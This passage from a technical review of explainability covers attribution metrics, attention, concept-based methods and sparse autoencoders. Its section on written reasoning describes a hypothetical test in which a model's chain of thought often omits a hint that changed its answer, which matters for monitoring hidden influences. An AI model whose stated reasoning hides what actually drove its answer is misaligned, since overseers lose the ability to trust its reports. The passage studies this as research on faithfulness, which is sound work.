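The metrics also disagree with each other. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* finds that deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain generally rank methods differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a series of tests to check whether explanations behave as they should. SHAP and LIME tied on its faithfulness test with California housing data, each with a 6% violation rate, but on a test of whether attributions respond in proportion, SHAP's rate was 51% and LIME's was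 33%.

*XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. This is reasonable for deciding which predictions to examine first, but several methods can mislead in the same way, as all five did with Clark and colleagues' watermark.

Researchers can also train models so that explanation methods agree on them. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. This also increased agreement among other methods. On the housing data, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME ranked in the same order rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost a little accuracy but stayed more accurate than a linear model. The penalty probably works by making the network closer to linear, and many methods agree on linear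 models. The added agreement may be useful, but this approach replaces the model and doesn't settle which explanation of the original was right.

*GRANITE* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and divides its inputs into regions where features interact less and depend less on one another. This can reduce disagreement between methods. In the OR model, for example, A makes no difference where B is 1, and the output equals A where B is 0. Methods should therefore differ little within each region, but the explanation now consists of several parts.

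### Attention weights as explanations

Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and mixes information from the words in those proportions. Because the weights are part of the model's computation, they look like an explanation of its output. Critics have disputed this since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published a paper against it and Serrano and Smith published another. In 2025, Seth and Sankarapu still cited attention as a design that seemed transparent but whose explanations people had good reason to doubt.

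A small calculation shows how both sides can have a point. Suppose three words carry the values 1, 1 and 0, and the model gives them attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The output is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.9. If we swap the first two weights, the output is still 0.9. A critic can say that the weights don't explain the output, because very different weights would also have produced it.

A defender can instead delete words and scale up the remaining weights to add to 1. Removing the first word then lowers the output to 0.5, while removing the second lowers it only to about 0.89, so by this test the first word matters far more, as its weight suggests. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is partly about whether an explanation should describe what this model relied on or what any model with the same output must have relied on. Weights are also harder to interpret in real networks, which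 have many layers, because by the later layers each word's position contains information from other words. A large weight on a position therefore needn't mean that the word itself was important.

### Written reasoning

A language model can also write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before answering. Moshkovitz and colleagues count this as a form of explanation. It is easier to read than a heatmap, but its faithfulness is no better defined, and a faithfulness percentage means little unless readers know which test produced it.

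Suppose researchers give a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. The hint changes the model's answer to C on 40 questions, and the written reasoning mentions the hint on 10 of those, so the reasoning is faithful 25% of the time by this test. The researchers also cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. This changes its answer on 70 of the 100 questions, which means that, by this second test, the model relies on its reasoning 70% of the time.

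The two rates are compatible because a model can need its written steps to reach an answer and still leave out the hint that influenced them. Even the 25% depends on whether the grading counts a passing mention of the professor or requires an admission that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

Cutting the reasoning short can also underestimate faithfulness, for the same reason that deletion fails in the OR example. On an easy sum, the model may be able to find the answer without writing out the steps. Removing them then leaves the answer unchanged, even if they describe exactly the calculation the model performed. A safety team that wants to catch hidden influences needs the hint test, while someone who wants to know whether the written reasoning affects the answer needs to alter that reasoning.

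### Whether correct explanations help people

All these tests score an explanation without anyone using it. Researchers tend to assume that explanations with higher scores help people understand the model better. Earlier studies comparing real explanation methods found little connection between scores and understanding, but the methods also produced different-looking heatmaps, so it was hard to tell what caused the results. Baer and colleagues varied only the correctness of the explanations.

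The researchers showed 200 people a series of jagged lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. Each line was a random walk of 200 steps with an extra peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random place. The walk itself had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap marked its location but highlighted peaks and valleys in the same way, so it didn't show people what to look for there. The researchers used no real AI and set the labels themselves, so they knew the correct explanation exactly.

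Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality. For one group, the highlighted stretch lay exactly on the peak or valley. For the other three, Baer and colleagues moved it sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. Everyone had 20 practice trials, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

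| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and it also fell between 85% and 70%. It did not detectably fall between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more, which is equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20 trials.

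The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. A slightly wrong heatmap might therefore do no harm, or might cause about three extra mistakes in 20.

The averages don't show how split people's scores were. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed close to guessing, while 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 trials right. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone a little less accurate.

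Some of the people who predicted well couldn't say what the AI was doing. Of the 23 in the 100% group, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. An abstract shape is hard to put into words, so some of them may have understood more than they wrote. A study would have counted all 23 as understanding the AI if it measured only their predictions, but about half if it measured only their descriptions of the rule.

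Asking people whether they understood would have been an even worse test. Accuracy was close to guessing in the 70% and 55% groups, yet 40% and 37% of people in them, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group.

The experiment has limits. Every group saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or were merely useless. Real methods also make mistakes other than shifting a highlight sideways, and experts looking at familiar data might notice them.

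These results give developers of explanation methods a reason to be careful with small gains. In this task, raising correctness from 55% to 70% brought no detectable benefit, while raising it from 70% to 85% helped. The value of a gain therefore depends on where on the scale it occurs. Nobody knows where current methods fall on that scale, and there is no way to convert a deletion score into a percentage of overlap. If a new method improves the deletion score by two points, its heatmaps do better on that deletion test, but it would take a study with users to show that anyone understands the model better.

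## Concepts: what it means for a network to have one

Baer and colleagues' heatmaps showed people only where to look. Concept-based methods try to identify what to look for by naming a property, such as stripes or wings. Of the 617 explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 31% concern concept-based explanations, more than any other topic. That share includes work on sparse autoencoders, whose latents people label with concepts afterwards.

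A network has no variable called "stripes", so somebody has to decide which part of its internal activity counts as stripes. One family of methods searches for the concept in a trained network. The other makes the network predict concepts as a step towards its answer.

### A direction for stripes

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent a concept as a direction among those numbers, the concept activation vector. To test whether an image classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes, an analyst takes these steps:

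1. Collect photographs of striped things (30 may be enough) and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, stands for "striped".
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how steeply the zebra output rises as the activations move along v.

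If a(x) is the list of activations and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra output, the slope in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero. A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" nearly always raises the zebra output, and 0.5 means no consistent effect. Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random sets, typically 500 times, and keep a result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

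Only the example photographs define the concept, so "striped" means whatever distinguishes them from the random photographs at the chosen layer. Changing either set of photographs or the layer can change the answer. In a simple version of the method, the vector is the average activation of the striped photographs minus that of the random ones. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the striped photographs average (3, 2). Random photographs averaging (1, 1) give the vector (2, 1), while a different set averaging (2, 3) gives (1, −1). If the zebra output rises by 1 for each unit of the first activation and by 2 for each unit of the second, its slope is 4 along the first vector and −1 along the second. Large random samples from the same collection seldom differ this much, but sets from different collections can.

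### Different photographs, different vectors

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much a concept's vector depends on the photographs used to compute it. They computed vectors for 32 concepts in one scene-classifying network, once with each of two public collections of labelled images. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet the vectors detected their concepts fairly well, on average ranking an image with the concept above one without it more than 85% of the time. In a layer with hundreds of numbers, many directions can separate the same images, so a vector's success at detecting rocks doesn't make it the unique direction for "rock".

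The TCAV score also depends on the random set. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that an analyst might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the concept activation vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables and text. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew.

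This happens because the score counts only the sign of each slope. Suppose that, out of 100 zebra photographs, 30 have a clearly positive slope, 30 a clearly negative one and 40 a slope of almost zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip all 40 together, so the score can jump between 0.3 and 0.7 however precisely the analyst estimates the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs with modest random sets. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead propose using all the examples to estimate one vector and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a slope near zero counts as about half. The 100 zebras would then score about 0.5 every time. A setting, α, controls how sharply the count changes around zero. Schnoor and colleagues derive one value of α that reproduces the average of many runs and another that gives the probability that the true slope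 is positive. These are different quantities, but each has a stated meaning. Neither remedy makes it more certain that the vector stands for stripes.

The choice of layer can reverse the result. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, built a dataset of small coloured shapes where they control which concepts determine each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another, although linear classifiers could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested. In 23% of cases with the shapes, and 14% with ordinary photographs, the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite direction to the rest.

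Nicolson and colleagues also examined a skin-cancer classifier, using concepts from dermatology such as "irregular streaks". Linear classifiers could hardly detect these concepts when random images served as the contrast (50% to 65% accuracy). The researchers then used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, and accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now closest to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". The two shared a contrast set, so both may partly have encoded the presence of any vascular structures. The TCAV scores still looked convincing, because irregular features counted towards cancer, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores.

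### Predicting the concepts first

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues popularised in 2020, seem to avoid the search for a direction. The first part of the network, the encoder, takes a photograph of a bird and gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.97 for "black wings". The second part, the head, predicts the species from those scores alone. A user can read the scores and correct them. If the encoder misses the black wings, the user can set that score to 1 and run the head again.

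Engineers can train the two parts separately, with the head learning from the true concept labels, or jointly. Joint training minimises

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the species)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. It requires each score to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent the score from carrying other information as well. This is leakage.

Suppose a model must tell apart two equally common species, A and B, and its only concept is "has wings". Both species have wings, so a head that received only the true answer, "yes", would have to guess. But the encoder can score wings at 0.90 for species A and 0.95 for species B. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept predictions are 100% accurate, and the head can tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.925. A user who asks why the model chose species B is told that the bird has wings, which is also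 true of species A.

Joint training favors this trick because it lowers the total error. The usual measure of error is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. By that measure, guessing between two species adds 0.69 per photograph, while scoring wings at 0.90 and 0.95 instead of 1 adds only 0.08 on average. If λ were 10, these particular scores would add more error than they remove, but scores of 0.99 and 0.995 could distinguish the species just as well and add about a tenth as much error.

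The damage appears when somebody intervenes on a score. If a birdwatcher sees a score of 0.90 for wings, knows that the bird has wings and sets the score to 1, the prediction changes from A to B.

### Measuring what leaks

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage as extra information. For concept i, their concepts-task leakage score is

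CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where y is the label, cᵢ the true concept and ĉᵢ the model's score for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the true concept provides no information about the species, and the model's score provides 1 bit, which is all there is to know. The leakage is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum, in a model whose concept accuracy is perfect. A companion score measures how much extra information the concept scores carry about one another.

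Real models can also leak without it showing in their accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D objects, and both predicted the concepts and the labels with an accuracy of 1.000. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model was unaffected, but the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below that of a head trained on the true concepts. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, and across eight datasets and settings the correlation between the CTL score and this kind of accuracy gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it.

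There are several rival measures of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then comparing how well they predict the label. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) use information theory, and found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to estimate it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a test in which the concept labels are shuffled among the training images, so that they carry no information about the picture or its class. If a model retrained on the shuffled labels still predicts the class better than chance, the information must have leaked.

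A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage (CTL) scores for four designs. An energy-based model scored by far the lowest, at 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. But that model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't need to carry extra information. The CTL score measures the information in the concept scores, but a user also needs to know whether the prediction depends on them.

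### Removing leakage or containing it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a stricter definition. If Z is the part of the network assigned to concept C, and X is the input, then Z must contain all the information about C and nothing more about X:

I(Z; X | C) = 0

Once we know that a bird has wings, the wing score must not reveal anything else about the photograph. Scores of 0.90 and 0.95 violate this requirement. To enforce it, Almudévar and colleagues add a small network that predicts Z from the true concept alone, and penalise Z for departing from that prediction. In the two-species example, the model would then be back to guessing, which would at least show that it needs another concept.

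Not everyone agrees that this is an improvement. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing "benign" leakage, which supplies what the concepts lack but stays separate from the part that a user changes. The two-species model could give both birds a wing score of 1 and record the species in a second, unnamed unit, so the birdwatcher's correction would do no harm.

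Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with only 22 named concepts. One model also had 500 unnamed units, and its training penalised wrong species predictions made with all the concepts set to their true values. It identified the species 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and correcting its concepts still helped. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starts, shared about as many (4.5).

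The paper concludes that the charge that leakage makes models "less interpretable" can't be tested until somebody defines interpretability. That is fair, but critics don't need a definition to test the narrower claim that the named concepts account for the prediction. The leaky model fails that test. Its extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, and comparing the five largest weights can miss the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but considers a partial explanation of an accurate model the better tradeoff.

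### A concept that is present but unused

Both families assume an answer to when a network has a concept. The possible answers differ widely, as a very small network shows. The network has two internal units. The first is 1 for triangles and 0 for other shapes, and the second is 1 for red shapes and 0 for others. The output "triangle" copies the first unit. Anyone can decode redness perfectly from the second unit, but that unit has no effect on the output.

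Now suppose that every red shape in the data is a triangle, and that half of the other shapes are triangles. The red shapes average (1, 1) and the others (0.5, 0), so subtracting the second average from the first gives (0.5, 1) as the vector for "red". The output has a slope of 0.5 along that vector for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, as if red always counted towards "triangle", although red makes no difference to the output. A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between red and non-red shapes gives the vector (0, 1) instead. The slope along that vector is zero, and the score is 0 because it counts only positive slopes. Users normally take a score of 0 to mean that red counts against "triangle".

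Nicolson and colleagues found something similar in a trained network. In one version of their dataset, triangles were the only red shapes, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so they think it is unlikely to have used colour. This shows that the network could recognise them without using red, but it may still have used it, because red was a perfectly reliable sign of a triangle in those images. Changing only a shape's colour would test this more directly.

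Proposed definitions of having a concept differ over the two-unit network:

| A network has the concept if ... | Does the small network have "red"? | What one may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| people can decode it from the activations | yes | the information is available at this layer |
| changing it changes the output | no, for the output "triangle" | this output depends on it |
| it matches how people use the word | unknown until somebody tries a red square | the name won't mislead |
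| it is a hidden variable that data can recover under stated conditions | depends on the data and assumptions | other researchers would find the same variable |

Decodability is enough for some purposes. If anyone can decode an applicant's sex from a bank's stored activations, the bank has a privacy problem whether or not its model uses that information. But decodability is poor evidence about how the model decides. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite work in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) showing that language models encode grammatical properties they don't need for their task, and that how accurately a property can be decoded needn't match how important it is for the model's behaviour. They recommend removing or changing the information to see whether later computation changes as expected.

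Experiments that change a network's activations can also mislead. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a two-part definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. Part of a network represents a concept if it activates when the input contains the concept, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. The vector (0.5, 1) seems to meet both conditions. Activity along it is 1.5 for red triangles, 0.5 for other triangles and 0 for everything else, and pushing the activations along it raises the output. But the output rises only because the vector is partly a triangle vector. To apply the second condition properly, an experimenter has to change redness alone, which requires already knowing which direction represents redness. Even then, the experiment shows only that the concept matters to an output, not what it does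 in the computation.

Matching human usage is a separate requirement. A unit that responds to every red triangle in the data might stand for "red" or for "red triangle", and high accuracy on similar images doesn't show which. People who define a concept by 30 photographs may also disagree about whether a pinstriped suit or a barcode belongs with the zebras. This definition must therefore specify whose usage counts and on which images.

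The fourth definition treats concepts as hidden variables that helped to produce the data. Almudévar and colleagues model images as the product of labelled concepts and other, unlabelled factors. Recovering hidden variables without labels requires strong assumptions. If a layer's activations are a linear mixture of independent hidden variables, and at most one of them follows a normal distribution, statistical methods can recover the variables, apart from their order and scale. But if two variables are both normal with the same spread, rotating them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the original pair of directions can't be identified from the activations.

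Labels don't always separate concepts either. In a third version of Nicolson and colleagues' dataset, red and triangle only appeared together, so the vectors for the two concepts became almost identical. More images of the same kind could not have separated them.

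## Sparse autoencoders: what an internal feature is

Concept methods start from a named concept, such as "red", and look for it inside the network, so they can't find anything that nobody thought to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a layer's activations into thousands of directions without being given any names, and people then try to label each one. Many researchers hoped that these directions would be the network's own features, but whether they are depends on what counts as a feature.

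### More features than dimensions

SAEs are useful because few neurons in large language models respond to a single property, where a neuron is one number in a layer's activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue could point 120 degrees apart. If only red is active, at strength 1, measuring the activations along each direction gives 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU removes the two false readings by setting them to zero. But if red and green are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5, and if all three are equally active, they cancel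 out.

Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the networks stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the networks stored four, and at 90% inactivity they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that barely overlap.

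Whether a feature counts as stored depends on the function used to read it. Suppose one number holds two features, A and B, that are never active together. A makes the number positive and B makes it negative. A ReLU can read A correctly, and a ReLU applied to the negated number can read B. A linear function can't, because any multiple of the number that gives the right value for A also changes when B is active. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines superposition relative to a class of reading functions and a tolerated error.

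### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For a list of activations x, they compute

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder gives each latent an activity of zero or more, and f is the list of those activities. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by its activity and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. In the standard version, training minimises

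‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero for any input. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

Nothing about the network under study determines three of the settings:

- **Dictionary size** is the number of latents. Researchers have trained SAEs with anything from 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of the same model.
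- **Sparsity** is how few latents are active at once. A larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse.
- **The activation rule** is the function σ. ReLU is the traditional choice. TopK keeps the k largest activities and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. BatchTopK sets one limit for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

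People label a latent by looking at the passages of text that activate it most. A language model can also write the label, and a second model can then use that label to predict which other passages activate the latent. The accuracy of those predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score.

### What researchers call a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, was too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature. The second, a property that people understand, would exclude any chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before people understand it. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular and thought it important not to commit to a definition too early.

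Four years later, researchers still use "feature" in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among its meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that people use the word both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, combines the two, treating features as activation patterns that people can interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also requires that the structure both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Ronge and colleagues use the word for a unit of the SAE itself.

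These meanings lead to different tests of an SAE:

| A feature is ... | A latent isn't one if ... |
|---|---|
| a direction that varies with some property | its activity doesn't follow the property |
| a property that people can understand | people can't say what activates it, or it misses clear cases |
| a unit that the network's computation uses | changing it makes no difference to later layers |
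| whatever the SAE finds | (no latent can fail) |

The last meaning is convenient but makes it impossible for an SAE to be wrong, just as LIME can't be wrong if "importance" means whatever LIME returns.

### When the wrong dictionary has the lower loss

SAE training can miss a feature even when every feature is a well-defined direction. Suppose a layer represents two features, a and b, as perpendicular unit vectors, and b occurs only when a does. For example, a could be "starts with S" and b could be "is the word 'short'". The activations are then a + b for "short" and a alone for other words that start with S.

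A dictionary with one latent for a and one for b needs both for "short", each with an activity of 1, so the penalty is 2. Another dictionary keeps the latent for a but replaces the latent for b with a merged one, which points halfway between the two directions:

m = (a + b) / √2

For "short", the merged latent alone gives exactly a + b with an activity of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. For other S-words, both dictionaries use the latent for a, with a penalty of 1.

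Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so only the penalty differs. If a occurs in 25% of inputs and b in 5%, the average penalty is 0.30 with separate latents and about 0.27 with the merged one, so training favours the merged dictionary. The encoder can easily produce this code by setting the activity of the "starts with S" latent to the amount of a minus the amount of b, which is 1 for most S-words and 0 for "short".

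Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss when one feature always accompanies another. They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAEs recovered all four, but when one occurred only with another, the SAEs merged the two as in the example.

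Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that particular word activated instead. Switching off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. When they first removed the part of that latent's direction that lay along "starts with S", switching it off had little effect. The model still used the first-letter information, but the SAE had put it in the "short" latent, where a person reading the labels wouldn't look for it.

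Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It also occurred in TopK SAEs. These have no explicit sparsity penalty, but they limit the number of active latents, so merging two into one leaves room for another.

We can call the merged dictionary wrong only if we have defined what a feature is. In the example, the activations are always a or a + b, so they can't show whether b is a separate feature. We know b is separate only because we built the example that way. In a real network, we would have to find out how later layers use the activations, such as whether they use the first letter of "short" in the same way as that of "sugar". The experiment with the "short" latent is evidence of this kind, but it covers only one task.

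A latent that doesn't respond when it should is a practical problem for anyone who uses it as a detector. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling those that activated a latent, then checked whether the latent responded. In an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of a sample of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

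Most of the clearly labelled latents were therefore fairly reliable. But Tian and colleagues tested only about a fifth of the latents they sampled, because they excluded those that were rarely active or stopped responding when a passage was shortened. Average reliability also fell as SAEs got wider.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

If SAEs found the network's own features, a larger dictionary should add the features that a smaller one missed and leave the rest unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

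They give an example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but "blue square" is a combination of "blue" and "square" rather than a new feature.

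Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs of different sizes on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, and one that made it worse duplicated something already there. They found both kinds, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar.

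To test whether latents were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only the labels of such parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

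These decompositions are suggestive but incomplete, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also had to be sparse, so its parts may themselves be combinations, such as "blue square". The finding that dictionary size changes which units appear is more secure. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

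### Changing the random seed

Even with all the settings fixed, two training runs can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only their random starting values. They matched the latents of one SAE with those of the other, counting a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

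By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Adding more runs produced matches for more latents, but slowly. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in no other run.

The labels didn't reliably show which latents would recur. Shared latents had higher interpretability scores on average, but many unshared ones were easy to interpret. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its best match in the other run was almost unrelated.

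The activation rule strongly affects these results. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this on GPT-2 with SAEs of 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. In a TopK SAE with 64 active latents, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. In a ReLU SAE with 62 active latents, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable. However, the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for TopK.

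Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and that removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Individual unstable latents rarely recurred across the 96 TopK runs, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in each run.

This can happen, for example, when features lie in a plane. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can represent any point on the plane. If another run finds three latents rotated by 60 degrees, each is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. None match at the 0.7 threshold, even though both sets describe the same plane. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while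 latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents spread over an effective 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Identifying their shared region therefore narrows down the possibilities much less than finding a single plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that rotation within a shared region may not explain every unstable latent.

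In one test, stability was a better sign than interpretability that a latent reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, few latents were stable, but some still received high interpretability scores. But a stable latent can be wrong. The merged latent in the absorption example lowers the loss, so every run could produce it.

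More data also keeps making dictionaries more reproducible long after other scores have stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, comparing dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched. After 50 million, 29% did.

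Ghosh and colleagues proved that the dictionaries will eventually match if training succeeds and all the best solutions contain the same directions in any order. But the second condition is in doubt, and it concerns only whether SAEs agree with each other. If the best solution is unique but contains absorbed features, more data will lead every run to the same mistake.

### A test with 3,200 known features

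Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured SAEs' mistakes directly by building artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each input by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four leading designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which arranges latents in a hierarchy. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and level of sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network.

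When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained at least 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

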